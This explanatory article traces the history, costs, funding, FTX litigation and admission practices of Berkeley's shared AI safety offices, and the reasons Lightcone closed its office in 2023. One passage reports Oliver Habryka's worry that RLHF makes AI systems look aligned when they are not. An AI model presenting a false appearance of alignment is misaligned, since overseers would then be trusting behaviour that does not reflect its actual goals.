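# Shared offices for AI safety researchers in Berkeley: the Lightcone Offices, Constellation and FAR Labs

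## What the shared offices are and why they arose in Berkeley

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even once it becomes more capable than the people who check its work. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how neural networks work internally, or write about law and policy. Some work at AI companies or universities. Many others work at small nonprofits or alone on grants, and since 2021 several shared offices in Berkeley, California, have given them a place to work.

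The best known of these offices are the Lightcone Offices, Constellation and FAR Labs. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the internet forum LessWrong, ran the Lightcone Offices until 2023. Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory, set up Constellation, which a separate nonprofit now runs. FAR AI, another research nonprofit, runs FAR Labs. Each is a hub, meaning a shared office that houses several AI safety organisations and independent researchers. An ordinary coworking company rents a desk to anyone who pays, but a hub's operator also considers a person's work, reputation or employer when deciding whom to admit.

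The offices offer different levels of access. Members have standing access, guests come in with a member, and short-term visitors stay for a few days or weeks. Fellows get a place for a fixed period through an application programme. An anchor organisation is one whose staff have their main office in a shared office and fill much of its space. In theory, newcomers have the most to gain from the offices. A newcomer is someone with no earlier job, grant or personal tie in AI safety, whether a student or an established researcher from another field.

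### Meals, talk and introductions

ES and Vaidehi, two members of the local community, told readers of *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* (2022) to expect well-stocked kitchens, full meals and nap rooms at the offices. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a researcher with a background in statistical physics recounts two weeks at Constellation, visiting the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit known for unusually theoretical work. Breakfast, lunch and dinner were free. On the first tour the visitor heard that fifteen to twenty safety organisations worked there, and was surprised that twenty existed anywhere. The visitor deliberately sat at different tables, where people talked mostly about their work, but also about consciousness, forecasting and the differences between Mandarin and Cantonese.

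The aim from the start was to get people from different organisations to talk. In an early job advertisement, Redwood Research described Constellation's purpose as "knowledge-sharing and collaboration between longtermist organizations". (Longtermists give great weight to the long-run future of humanity, and many of them regard AI as a leading threat to it.) Redwood used the same advertisement to seek a sous chef and a "member experience manager". In a testimonial on Constellation's website, Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, describes lunches full of discussion about AI's future. The operator chose that quotation to promote the place, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the visiting physicist had no such motive and describes much the same thing.

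Ben Pace, who helped run the Lightcone Offices, complained when the offices closed that members had done little to invest in one another. He named Alex Mennen's mathematics talks as one of the exceptions.

Introductions matter as much as conversation, as the physicist's route into Constellation shows. The physicist met Mike Winer, a postdoctoral researcher affiliated with ARC, at a workshop in New York, and they found they had acquaintances in common. Winer later visited Yale, the two had dinner, and an invitation followed. The account doesn't mention an application form. In Berkeley, the physicist received small research problems from ARC, which usually hires people after a ten-week stay as a visiting researcher.

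### Why Berkeley

Most members of the early hubs came from two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationality community. EA, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, has been a main source of money and recruits for AI safety. The rationality community formed around LessWrong, where people discuss how to reason better and where many early arguments about AI risk first appeared. ES and Vaidehi wrote that the two overlapped far more in Berkeley than in any other EA community, and that most senior people there were longtermists working on AI safety.

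The organisations had arrived over some fifteen years. According to *The SF Bay Area*, a reference page on LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, moved to the region in February 2005 under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. Its staff said at the time that the move would put them in better contact with donors. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in 2013. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills at workshops, was also in Berkeley. In 2016 the university gained its own AI safety centre, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. ARC and Redwood Research both began in 2021.

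People in the community disagree about why they gathered in one place. ES and Vaidehi credited "founders' effects", the tendency of a movement to stay where its first organisations started. A reader replied that of the groups they named, only CFAR had started in the Bay Area. The reader said GiveWell and MIRI had moved there to be near their funders, so "funders' effects" would be a better term. The guide now mentions both. Another reader said the local AI industry and the universities at Stanford and Berkeley would justify putting safety organisations there even if the field were starting from scratch. A participant in the discussion of *Say nay to the Bay as the default* thought the reasons were mostly historical. In their view, the Bay Area is a Schelling point, a place people choose because they expect others to choose it, and leaving would take a large organisation weeks or months.

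These explanations are compatible, since donors and the technology industry may have drawn the first arrivals, who in turn may have drawn many of the later ones. The offices' history fits this. When Oliver Habryka announced in October 2021 that the LessWrong team was becoming Lightcone Infrastructure and had opened an office, one reader asked for something similar in New York. The reader had a friend in finance who wanted to work on AI safety but expected every employer to require a move to the Bay Area, away from his partner, his house and a city he knew. A member of the Lightcone team replied that the team would love to build elsewhere, but that the Bay Area's existing organisations had given it a foothold, while other cities presented a chicken-and-egg problem.

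By then, people had long argued about whether moving to the Bay Area was beneficial. CFAR's 2017 impact report found that moving there because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had risen. This is weak evidence that the move itself helped, since the people most committed to the work were probably also the most likely to move for it. The LessWrong page quotes an opposing complaint from around the same time, that people came for a community but instead found a handful of well-connected insiders whose time everybody wanted.

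### Research that stayed off the page

Conversation over lunch mattered more in AI safety because the field did not publish everything. Another writer quoted on the LessWrong page, writing before the pandemic, thought that in-person discussion had "far outstripped the pace of what's publicly available in blog post format". Researchers often posted what they did write on forums, rather than in the journals and conferences where a machine learning researcher would normally find it.

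The most detailed account of this concerns Redwood Research. In *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, an anonymous group that included two technical safety researchers wrote that a significant fraction of Redwood's work had never been made public. Many of its results appeared only on the Alignment Forum, which machine learning researchers outside AI safety seldom read or cite. Conferences had accepted two of its papers.

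The critics also gave reasons a laboratory might work this way. Some safety researchers fear that publishing will help others build more powerful systems, though the critics did not think this explained Redwood's choices. Early results change fast, and Redwood meant many of its experiments to guide its own plans. It also hoped to influence researchers at the large AI companies through personal relationships formed at Constellation. The critics found these reasons mostly unconvincing. They estimated that writing up a project takes 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort, and argued that a laboratory needs the write-up anyway to bring new staff up to speed.

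They gave Redwood as an example of how working in the right office could help an organization. Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, barely needed publications to judge the laboratory because it already knew Redwood's plans and current thinking. Open Philanthropy's staff, many of whom worked from Constellation, had close ties to Redwood's staff and board.

The critics admitted they might have something to gain, but they withheld their names, so readers cannot check their interests. Anyone can count conference papers, but the claims about unpublished work rest on what some of them had seen, and Redwood is only one laboratory. Still, if their account is roughly right, a researcher at Constellation could ask over lunch about an experiment that someone in another city might never hear of.

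Training programmes gave less experienced people access to such conversations. The best known is MATS, originally called SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. It ran in Berkeley in the summer of 2022, and many of its participants spent two and a half months in the Lightcone Offices.

### Money before and after FTX

Philanthropy paid for most of this. The largest funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 to reflect its growing number of donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone's team had built the software the fund used to choose grants and had helped the fund give away more than $30 million by the autumn of 2021.

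Money seemed plentiful at that point. Habryka's October 2021 announcement offered salaries 30 per cent below industry rates, which he expected to start at $150,000 a year. Several readers objected that a movement so "flush with cash" should not underpay anyone, and one estimated its wealth at about $5 million per active member. In February 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a new grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became another large source of money for AI safety and other causes. By that summer, according to ES and Vaidehi, staff of both the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy were working from Constellation, so grantmakers shared a building with people who lived on grants.

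FTX collapsed that November, and the Future Fund's team resigned. They wrote in a letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Redwood Research was among those that never received a promised grant. The following March, a member of the Lightcone team, answering a reader's question under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, said that scarcer funding might force some changes at LessWrong.

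The funding slump did not last. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Other donors have grown as well. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the grantmaker Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. The Lightcone Offices, which had opened during a funding boom, closed during the slump, but the hubs that outlived them have since worked in a much better-funded field.

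### Timeline

Constellation's opening is the only date that is still approximate. Redwood Research's early advertisement for Constellation staff most likely dates from late 2021, and people from ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy were already working there when it appeared. The advertisement is undated, but it links to a project update "from September", Redwood began only in 2021, and the office was expanding by the time Redwood advertised again, with a deadline of 13 May 2022.

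- August 2021: the LessWrong team, soon to become Lightcone Infrastructure, opens the Lightcone Offices.
- Late 2021, at the latest: Redwood Research opens Constellation.
- November 2022: FTX collapses, and the Future Fund ends with it.
- March 2023: FAR AI, until then an anchor organisation at the Lightcone Offices, opens FAR Labs, a date Ben Goldhaber gives in *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. The Lightcone Offices close on 24 March.
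- September 2023: Lightcone finishes renovating Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings, and offers it for hire in Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*. Lighthaven mainly hosts events and programmes and has few permanent residents.

Constellation has since passed from Redwood to an independent nonprofit, the Constellation Institute.

These offices may have widened access to what the field knew, concentrated it among people who were already inside, or done both. If they widened access, newcomers should have been able to get in without knowing anyone and learn things there that they could not have picked up elsewhere. Signs of concentration would be that places went mostly to people with funding, employers or friends in the field, and that life became harder for those left outside. ES and Vaidehi wrote in 2022 that anyone could apply to be a regular member,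 but that applicants were unlikely to get in and might never learn why.

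## The Lightcone Offices, 2021 to 2023: cost, use and admission

A small team that had begun by running a website decided who was admitted to the Lightcone Offices. Habryka founded the team in 2017 to revive LessWrong, because he thought the failing forum was holding the rationality community back. Four years later he still thought the website mattered, but no longer thought it was enough. When the team announced its new name, Lightcone Infrastructure, in October 2021, it said it had also helped build two other forums, helped run hundreds of meetups, and held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people whose work it thought reduced the risk of human extinction. The old name had become confusing, since "the LessWrong team" now meant both the whole organisation and the group inside it that ran the site. The new name comes from physics, where an event's light cone covers everything the event could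 still affect. Habryka liked it as a symbol of how much humanity could yet achieve.

The office was the first project of a "campus team" with much larger plans. The announcement invited anyone who wanted to build a campus of 1,000 people to get in touch. A team member, replying to a reader, imagined a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area within five to ten years, and smaller ones in other cities. There was also talk of bringing in consultants to write literature reviews or build websites for members.

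The team started small because it didn't yet know whether people wanted an office. It rented space in a WeWork, a commercial coworking building, and had the office running within three weeks. An ordinary lease would have taken longer to sign and committed Lightcone for one to two years. The team then spent about a year working out where to move permanently, and often wanted to be able to leave at two months' notice. In March 2022, for example, Habryka and a colleague called about a coworking building in Berkeley and visited it that evening, but took it no further. The office was still in the WeWork when it closed.

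### How many people came

The best evidence of use is a graph of keycard data that Lightcone published when it announced the closure. The graph shows how many different people came in with a keycard in each week of 2022 except the first three. Members often brought guests, who had no keycards, so Lightcone thought the true number of visitors was 30 to 50 per cent higher. It also guessed that another 200 to 300 people had visited as guests, at parties or outside the period of the graph, which would bring the total to between 500 and 600.

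By subtraction, roughly 300 different people must have used a keycard during 2022. Far fewer had lasting access. In a discussion two years later, the Lightcone team put the number with "approximately permanent access" at a hundred or more. Many of the other keyholders presumably had access for a limited time, as the participants in SERI MATS did.

Keycard counts are a crude measure. Someone who came in once a week for lunch counts the same as someone who worked there every day, and the data don't show who talked to whom or separate newcomers from people who had worked in the field for years. The total of 500 to 600 is even less reliable, because it includes people who may only have come to a party. But the figures do show that the office was busy enough to establish that people wanted one, which is what the WeWork was meant to test.

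### What the offices cost

In round numbers, Lightcone reported monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors. It guessed that its staff's time cost another $75,000 a year. The table divides these costs among 100 members.

| Item | Per month | Per year | Per member per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | $840,000 | $700 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $420,000 | $350 |
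| Contractors | $5,000 | $60,000 | $50 |
| Lightcone staff time | $6,250 | $75,000 | $63 |
| Total | $116,250 | $1,395,000 | $1,163 |

The office cost about $1.4 million a year, or about $1,160 a month for each member. With 120 members, it would have cost about $970 each. Some of the money paid for food for guests and participants in training programmes, who were not members. The staff estimate of $75,000 looks plausible, since Lightcone expected its salaries to start at $150,000 and the estimate is half of that. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of each week at the office, and ideally half, just to keep track of how it was working.

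Lightcone admitted that the WeWork's rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, so a suitable office would have cost about $46,700 a month. The extra $23,300 a month came to $280,000 a year, a fifth of the whole budget. Without it, the cost per member would have been about $930 a month. In return, Lightcone got an office in three weeks and could leave easily, as it eventually did. Pace told members about the closure on 26 January 2023, just under two months before it happened. He offered to put anyone who wanted to keep a room in touch with WeWork, which charged between $1,000 and $6,000 a month per room, depending on the number of desks.

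One reader multiplied the published costs by eighteen months and got about $2.1 million. A member of the Lightcone team replied that the real total was probably closer to $3 million, because Lightcone had rented two floors for five or six months. During that time the rent was nearer $140,000 a month and the food bill was higher. The published costs also left out furniture, which the same person estimated at $136,000 by adding up the cost of desks, chairs and couches and doubling it to cover everything else. Lightcone expected to reuse about half of the furniture.

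These items are enough to explain the gap of roughly $900,000. The second floor's rent comes to between $350,000 and $420,000. If the food bill doubled along with the space, that adds about $200,000. The office was also open for a month or two longer than the reader had assumed, at about $116,000 a month. Furniture brings the total extra to between about $780,000 and $1 million. The $1.4 million is therefore a fair estimate of the yearly cost of one floor, based on a normal month, but $3 million is the better figure for the whole experiment.

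A third figure covers housing as well as the office. While raising money in June 2023, Habryka told a prospective donor that Lightcone had spent $2.25 million over the previous year on "Lightcone Offices & Lighthouses". The Lighthouses were residences for which Lightcone paid the rent, cleaning and repairs. By January 2023 the first had closed, and the second was due to stay open until its lease ended a few months later.

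The $2.25 million is about $850,000 more than a year of the office at the published rates. Habryka didn't say how much of it was spent on the Lighthouses. If Lightcone had its second floor during that year, the extra rent and food would account for around $600,000 of the difference, leaving about $250,000 for the Lighthouses and everything else. If it had the second floor earlier, the Lighthouses could have cost several times as much. Either way, dividing the $2.25 million by the number of office members overstates the cost of a desk.

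Lightcone paid nearly all of this itself. Its team has since said that one of the main differences between the offices and Lighthaven is that it mostly charges people to use Lighthaven. At the offices, a member's desk and meals were in effect a grant of about $14,000 a year, on top of any salary or research grant.

### Who paid, and what FTX's creditors wanted back

Three funders supplied most of the money. In reply to a reader, Habryka listed Lightcone's income for 2022 as $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $4 million from the FTX Future Fund in three payments, and $1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn also lent $3.3 million for construction at the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel Lightcone had bought, and not for the office. Excluding the loan, FTX provided about 42 per cent of that year's income.

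Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* describes the Open Philanthropy money as two grants over two years for general support, and mentions the offices and LessWrong as examples of Lightcone's work. The wiki marks the entry as having failed its source check, but the amount matches the one Habryka gave. In its appeal for donations the following summer, *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* (2023), Lightcone called Open Philanthropy its largest funder and Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its second largest.

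Lightcone could spend general support on anything, so nobody can say which funder paid for which part of the office. The office opened in August 2021, and all of FTX's money arrived in 2022. That money may well have helped Lightcone to expand, but it did not create the office, since the team had already set up its prototype.

After FTX went bankrupt, the people winding it up began looking for money to recover for its customers and other creditors. In May 2024 they sued over the grants to Lightcone. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists defendants including CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure and the company that held the hotel. CFAR is named first because Lightcone was legally one of its projects. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, the estate wanted back $4.9 million, made up of a $2 million grant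 in March 2022 and fourteen later transfers worth $2.9 million. Protos separately counts a further $1 million deposit on the hotel.

Habryka gave a different account that June. He said Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants, and that the $1 million deposit was still with the company that had handled the sale and had never belonged to Lightcone. His two figures add up to almost exactly the $4.9 million the estate was asking for, so that sum probably includes the deposit, and Protos seems to have counted it twice. He wrote that nearly all the grant money had gone to the work FTX meant it for, mostly the offices, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Lightcone had offered the estate about $700,000 out of some $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate turned this down without naming a figure of its own.

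Several readers were not satisfied. One pointed out that Effective Ventures, the charity group that housed several large EA projects, had paid the estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. This reader asked why Lightcone hadn't returned the money unprompted, given how much Habryka had written about the harm FTX did, and noted that having spent it was not necessarily a legal defence. Another thought fairness also favoured returning the money, because Lightcone had got some good work out of the grants while FTX's victims had got nothing.

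Habryka answered that Lightcone had already spent or promised the money when the fraud came to light, and that it was in debt until about the third quarter of 2023. He had asked Open Philanthropy for funds to repay creditors, and it had declined. He also admitted that he had not answered some of the estate's letters, on the advice of lawyers, and said he had come to think the advice was "kind of a mistake". As a defendant he had an interest in presenting Lightcone's conduct well, though this last admission did not help him.

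The two sides seem to have settled eventually. An anonymous forum user, CinnasVerses, quotes a sentence, apparently by someone at Lightcone or CFAR, thanking "Jaan and SFC" for helping to fund a "settlement with the FTX estate". Jaan is presumably Jaan Tallinn. The evidence is weak because the user doesn't name the document or give an amount or date. If the quotation is accurate, the estate recovered some money, and one of Lightcone's remaining funders helped repay what FTX had given.

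### Who worked there

When the Lightcone Offices closed, three organisations had their main office there. One was FAR AI, which soon opened its own office. The others were AI Impacts, which studies how and when advanced AI might arrive, and Encultured, a start-up that planned to use a video game as a testing ground for AI safety. Before announcing the closure, Pace individually interviewed the leaders of these organisations and thirteen other people who worked in the office, for about 45 minutes each.

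The individuals included people with very different approaches to alignment. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, ran a series of exercises there called Framing Practica. Some of the people developing shard theory, an attempt to explain how a learning system acquires its values, also worked together in the office. Pace mentioned Wentworth and the shard theory researchers among the few who had put real effort into the people around them.

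SERI MATS participants were the largest known group of less experienced people in the office. Pace had doubts about giving many of them a long stay before Lightcone's team had got to know them. He would have preferred to start with a workshop of about four days, think through problems with the participants, and then invest in a smaller number of the best. Still, he timed the closure to avoid disrupting the programme's mentorships, which suggests that some were still running in the office in early 2023.

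His proposal would have saved money and given Lightcone more say over whom it supported. It would also have made entry harder for people who don't show their abilities in four days, or who don't make a good impression on the people running the workshop. Under the existing arrangement, people could be admitted because a training programme had accepted them, even if nobody at Lightcone knew them.

### Whom Lightcone invited

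The Lightcone team decided who else to admit. In a message to members explaining why he wanted to stop running the office, which Lightcone later published, Pace gave two grounds for most invitations. One was that the team respected, or was excited by, a person's work on reducing existential risk. The other was that a person or organisation was in good standing among effective altruists and longtermists. Evidence of this could include widely read research, major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, or having founded organisations that had achieved a lot. An organisation's good standing extended to its staff and affiliates.

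He also said that Lightcone didn't invite people it thought many others would find repellent to work beside, for example because they lacked basic social skills or seemed frightening. He said it also excluded people it believed had broken important norms by lying or committing sexual assault.

Pace wrote that good standing had "really dominated" many of his admission choices over the previous twelve months, and he regretted it. He thought that more and more of the people who qualified this way had done no great work that he knew of and didn't seem to be there because they cared about ethics. He was arguing for closure and was angry with the EA movement at the time, so his view of the members' motives deserves some caution. His description of the admission rule is more reliable, because he had made many of the decisions and was criticising them in front of the people he had let in.

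The rule was hard on newcomers, who could gain good standing in the field only by joining an organisation that already had it. Otherwise they had to qualify on the first ground, the team's respect for their work, and the team would have had to come across that work. A talented stranger could perhaps get noticed by writing on LessWrong, which Lightcone ran, but a researcher who published only in machine learning journals would have had a harder time.

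Open Philanthropy and FTX paid for much of the office, and a large grant from either also helped a person get in. This saved the team effort, since the funders had already vetted their grantees. But researchers whom the grantmakers had overlooked were likely to miss out on the desks, meals and company as well, even though they probably needed them more.

The exclusions also troubled Habryka. In October 2022, before FTX collapsed, he wrote a long list of worries about the field, which Lightcone later published with the news of the closure. He recalled very strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but "socially slightly awkward". He had given in to it, and thought this was "probably a terrible mistake".

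Habryka's description doesn't quite match Pace's. Pace wrote of people who lacked basic social skills or whom many found scary, while the people Habryka had in mind were only a little awkward. The team may have started with a reasonable wish to keep the office pleasant and then applied it more widely than either man thought right. Neither wrote how many people Lightcone turned away for this reason or where the pressure came from, and there is no known account from the people it turned away. But awkwardness is a poor guide to research quality, and many of the field's early thinkers came from an internet forum, where they could take part without socializing in person.

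## Why the Lightcone Offices closed

In October 2022, Habryka wrote a list of seventeen worries, including his regret about the people he had kept out. Only one item mentions the Lightcone Offices. Most of the others concern AI research and the people doing it, and together they made him fear that much of his recent work had been bad for the world. Three months later, Lightcone told its members that the office would close.

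### October 2022 to March 2023

The team originally planned to move the office from the WeWork to the Rose Garden Inn, but by the autumn of 2022 it had doubts. In a later reply to a reader, someone who was evidently Pace defended the money spent during the office's last six months or so, when the team already expected to do something quite different afterwards. That period began around late September 2022, well before FTX collapsed. This fits Habryka's statement to members that he had begun to doubt the community before the collapse, which then greatly strengthened his doubts.

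In the weeks before the announcement, Pace held his sixteen interviews with people who worked in the office. He asked how the closure would affect them and how Lightcone could make it easier, so Habryka had probably more or less decided to close the offices by then. Pace announced the closure on Slack on Thursday 26 January 2023, writing that Habryka had made the decision and that he agreed with it. The team opened a separate channel for questions about its reasoning and offered to discuss the closure over lunch the next day.

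One member asked how building the office could have done more harm than good. Habryka answered with a message about FTX and the AI companies, then pasted in his October list. Pace posted his own reasons. Some weeks later he copied the announcement into an open thread on LessWrong, and about a month after that, in mid-March, a colleague prodded him and Habryka into publishing their reasoning too. The office held a goodbye party on its last day, Friday 24 March.

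Lightcone published chat messages rather than a considered review. Habryka said he might write a longer retrospective some time. Pace had written his reasons quickly and edited them lightly before publication. One reader complained that the suggestion that two whole communities might be doing net harm was "a hell of a take" to bury in a post about closing offices. A member of the team replied that they were still working through their thoughts and hadn't wanted to present an official position. The messages are candid, since both men were writing to people who were about to lose their desks, but neither ranked his reasons or said which would have been enough by itself.

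### Habryka's argument

Habryka gave the core of his case in three paragraphs of the announcement. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The office was valuable mainly because it helped an existing community of effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers to do more.
2. Helping that community was worthwhile only if it was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems.
3. He had come to doubt that it was.
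4. The office helped the community more or less indiscriminately, so it would strengthen the harmful parts along with the good ones.
5. The chance of doing harm was now too high to justify the effort, energy and money.

Habryka wrote that he respected many of the members and was glad about Lightcone's overall effect on the community, and he did not go so far as to conclude that the office had done harm. He thought that in many possible futures, perhaps most, he would return to building things for the community, but for the time being he wanted a clean break and some space to think.

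In this argument, the office multiplies the effect of the work done there. If it makes everyone who works there a tenth more productive, it adds a tenth to the net good or harm their work does. Making the office cheaper or smaller changes the size of the effect but doesn't turn harm into benefit. Pace made a related point when he wrote that the right response to uncertainty is usually not to go at half speed.

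He also supported the claim that the office's value depended on the community. In the discussion under the post, he argued that free offices are worthwhile only where teams are already doing good projects and incentives are sound. There, the person handing out desks doesn't need much judgement, because people will use the desks well anyway. Elsewhere, he said, people will come for the free desks and say whatever the donor hopes to hear.

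### Why he doubted the community

FTX was the obvious example. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent effective altruist for years. Habryka thought the fraud was unusual in scale, but he saw the attitudes behind it elsewhere in the community, including a casual approach to honesty and a readiness to push ahead with any plan whose expected results looked good. He had met some of this directly while running LessWrong. Several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts or warn their authors, for instance for claiming that OpenAI did not take alignment very seriously. None of them had first tried to argue with the posts in public.

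Habryka also suspected that alignment research was speeding up the technology it was supposed to make safe. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers had helped develop. In RLHF, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Habryka guessed that the method had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, brought a great deal of investment into the field and perhaps set off a race between Microsoft and Google. He also feared that RLHF made systems look aligned when they weren't.

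Habryka also worried that a substantial share of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. Readers challenged him in the comments on Lightcone's post. One of them, Thomas, put the share at 10 to 20 per cent, while Habryka put it at around 70 per cent of funding and full-time staff. Habryka included practically all of DeepMind's alignment work. Rohin Shah, who worked there, estimated that such work made up about 10 per cent of the effort of the two teams he had in mind, or 20 per cent during one earlier project. Habryka answered that he had got his impression from Shah himself. They concluded that Habryka had probably mistaken a remark about Shah's collaborators on that project for a description of the whole safety team.

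Another reader thought some of the gap came from different ideas of who belonged to the field, since Habryka seemed to include many grant recipients who had produced little alignment research. Still, one of the more damaging items on his list rested partly on a misunderstanding that nobody had discovered until he published the list.

Habryka was more troubled by the community's part in founding AI companies. He believed that its ideas and people had played a substantial role in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the world might be better off without any of them. He described Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of research on more capable AI to have influence later, and then behaving more responsibly than its competitors. That plan depends on trusting the company's leaders, and Habryka wrote that he could judge their character only marginally better than that of FTX's leaders.

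How much harm this did depends partly on how much sooner advanced AI will arrive as a result. One participant in the discussion, who was very angry about it, guessed about five years. Another put the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade at only 3 per cent. A third argued that computer chips would have become cheap enough for somebody to try the same things anyway. This reader thought that even if the community had given AI research a ten-year head start, a world without the community would have reached human-level AI less than four years later, and with companies that cared less about safety. A member of the Lightcone team who had helped revive LessWrong wasn't sure he would trade the site's whole history, including its early work on describing the alignment problem, for five more years. So people inside Lightcone could accept much of Habryka's account and still disagree about whether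 the community had done more harm than good.

Finally, many alignment researchers had told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly in their social environment. Some said their ideas improved when they left Berkeley or kept their distance from the core of the community. This worry bears more directly on an office than the others do, because if gathering in Berkeley makes people think worse, an office that draws them there does harm even when the community's goals and ethics are sound. But the evidence is hearsay, and Habryka admitted he didn't know whether the people who left had become more productive. He gave no numbers, and those who were happier for leaving may have been more likely to tell him.

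He was suspicious of his own motives, too. He wrote that part of his gloom might come from seeing his social world grow more professional and lose what he had liked about it, and that people in that position often invent elaborate reasons why the old ways were better. He also felt threatened by the rising status of machine learning skills. These admissions are a reason to give more weight to the items that others could check, though they don't refute the list.

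### Pace's reasons

Several of Pace's reasons would apply to any organisation that runs an office. To oversee it properly he had to travel between two sites, which made it much harder for the team to concentrate. The work was stressful and took time from other projects. One person who had worked in the office almost from the start thought that deciding who could get something for free had "burned out" the team.

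He also found it hard to experiment with an office. He might want to help people start projects, learn new concepts or hold their arguments to a higher standard, but an office provider has mostly promised to supply a basic resource and then stay out of the way. He would have preferred something like a continuous festival, with workshops and retreats for different audiences and perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers. He was also disappointed by how little members had invested in each other.

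Pace's practical reasons don't fully explain the closure. They support changing the office a great deal, but they don't explain a clean break with the people in it. Moving into the Rose Garden Inn, as Lightcone had planned, would have put the office and the team's other big project in one place, removed most of the travelling, and given Pace a building where he could run events beside a smaller office.

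Pace thought EA had become much more careerist over the previous two years, with more networking and more people who wanted interesting, well-paid jobs with pleasant colleagues. One of his interviewees often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in a piece of research or trying to work out how to get rewarded, because both kinds of people asked similar questions. Pace remembered somebody who joined the office to work on a project and was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". Yudkowsky founded MIRI and wrote much of the early material on LessWrong, and Christiano founded ARC. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities this person had in mind, the person admitted not knowing much about him and said a colleague often used the phrase.

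Pace also objected to where the movement's resources ended up. He named FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Centre for Effective Altruism among the projects that had done well without, in his view, being built on integrity and a concern for truth. Groups he thought were built on those values, such as MIRI, CFAR and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had shut down or gone without support. If Lightcone's work mainly benefited projects like FTX and OpenAI, he wanted to do something else.

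Habryka and Pace agreed on the decision but had somewhat different reasons. Pace later explained that for most of the office's life, including its last six months, he had thought the community worth supporting. He wanted to move on mainly because he believed the team could do something greater with its time. Habryka questioned whether the office improved the world at all. Pace pointed out that this was a much stronger reason to stop, because a team that is only missing a better opportunity can carry on for a while without hurting anyone.

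### Does a bad movement make a bad office?

The most thorough critic in the discussion went through Habryka's list and asked how each item related to the office. Training AI models on internet text might be a bad idea, the critic argued, but people didn't need the office to do it. The critic also had the impression that people in the office strongly disapproved of bringing advanced AI closer. Finally, the critic argued that an office helps some parts of a community more than others, so it could do good even if the community as a whole did harm.

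Pace answered that a clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics could gain a good reputation among effective altruists, get into the office, persuade other talented people there to join a project they believed would do good, and then use them for something corrupt. The critic doubted that anybody could do this without already having money or power, and thought Bankman-Fried had owed his standing to his wealth. Pace replied that Bankman-Fried had also earned it through his years in the community, his ethical views and the respected people who worked with him. Pace thought Lightcone would have let Bankman-Fried in if the office had existed five years earlier, when Bankman-Fried was starting his trading firm Alameda, and he had asked to join.

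An office could plausibly lead to a disaster this way, and the scenario fits the admission rule, which relied heavily on good standing. But it is hypothetical, since Bankman-Fried built his companies without the Lightcone Offices, and Pace didn't say that anyone like him had ever worked there.

Habryka seems to have offered a more direct link. Replying to a reader who worked on AI safety in France, he wrote that a huge part of what the office did was to cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, or to support those companies in other ways. If that is true, it largely answers the objection, at least for anyone who agrees with him about the companies. He gave no figures. The three organisations with their main offices there were not AI companies of that kind, so his claim must depend on where individual members, guests and trainees went afterwards. There is no known count of them.

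The French reader was surprised by the claim and asked why Lightcone hadn't chosen better people, since it controlled who could use the offices. Pace replied that Lightcone had been trying to support the EA community and had no right to decide alone who belonged to it. He had avoided some parts of the movement that he thought horrendous, but had regularly tried to welcome people from poorly connected places, such as the first effective altruist from some country, even when he wasn't excited about their work. He had asked himself what "a good custodian of the EA community" would do with the office, rather than what he or Lightcone would like.

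He compared Lightcone to the recruitment department of a large company. The department may run well, and its staff may like the choices they make, but if the chief executive is stealing or the product is unethical, they are still helping the company. The comparison works less well for an office that picks its members on the merits of their research than for one that serves a whole movement, because the more selective office need not recruit for the rest of the movement. The French reader's objection therefore has some force. The office was indiscriminate because Lightcone had chosen to serve the EA community broadly, and it could have chosen otherwise. Pace had come close to saying so when he told members that he wanted "a far more discerning boundary" around whatever he built next.

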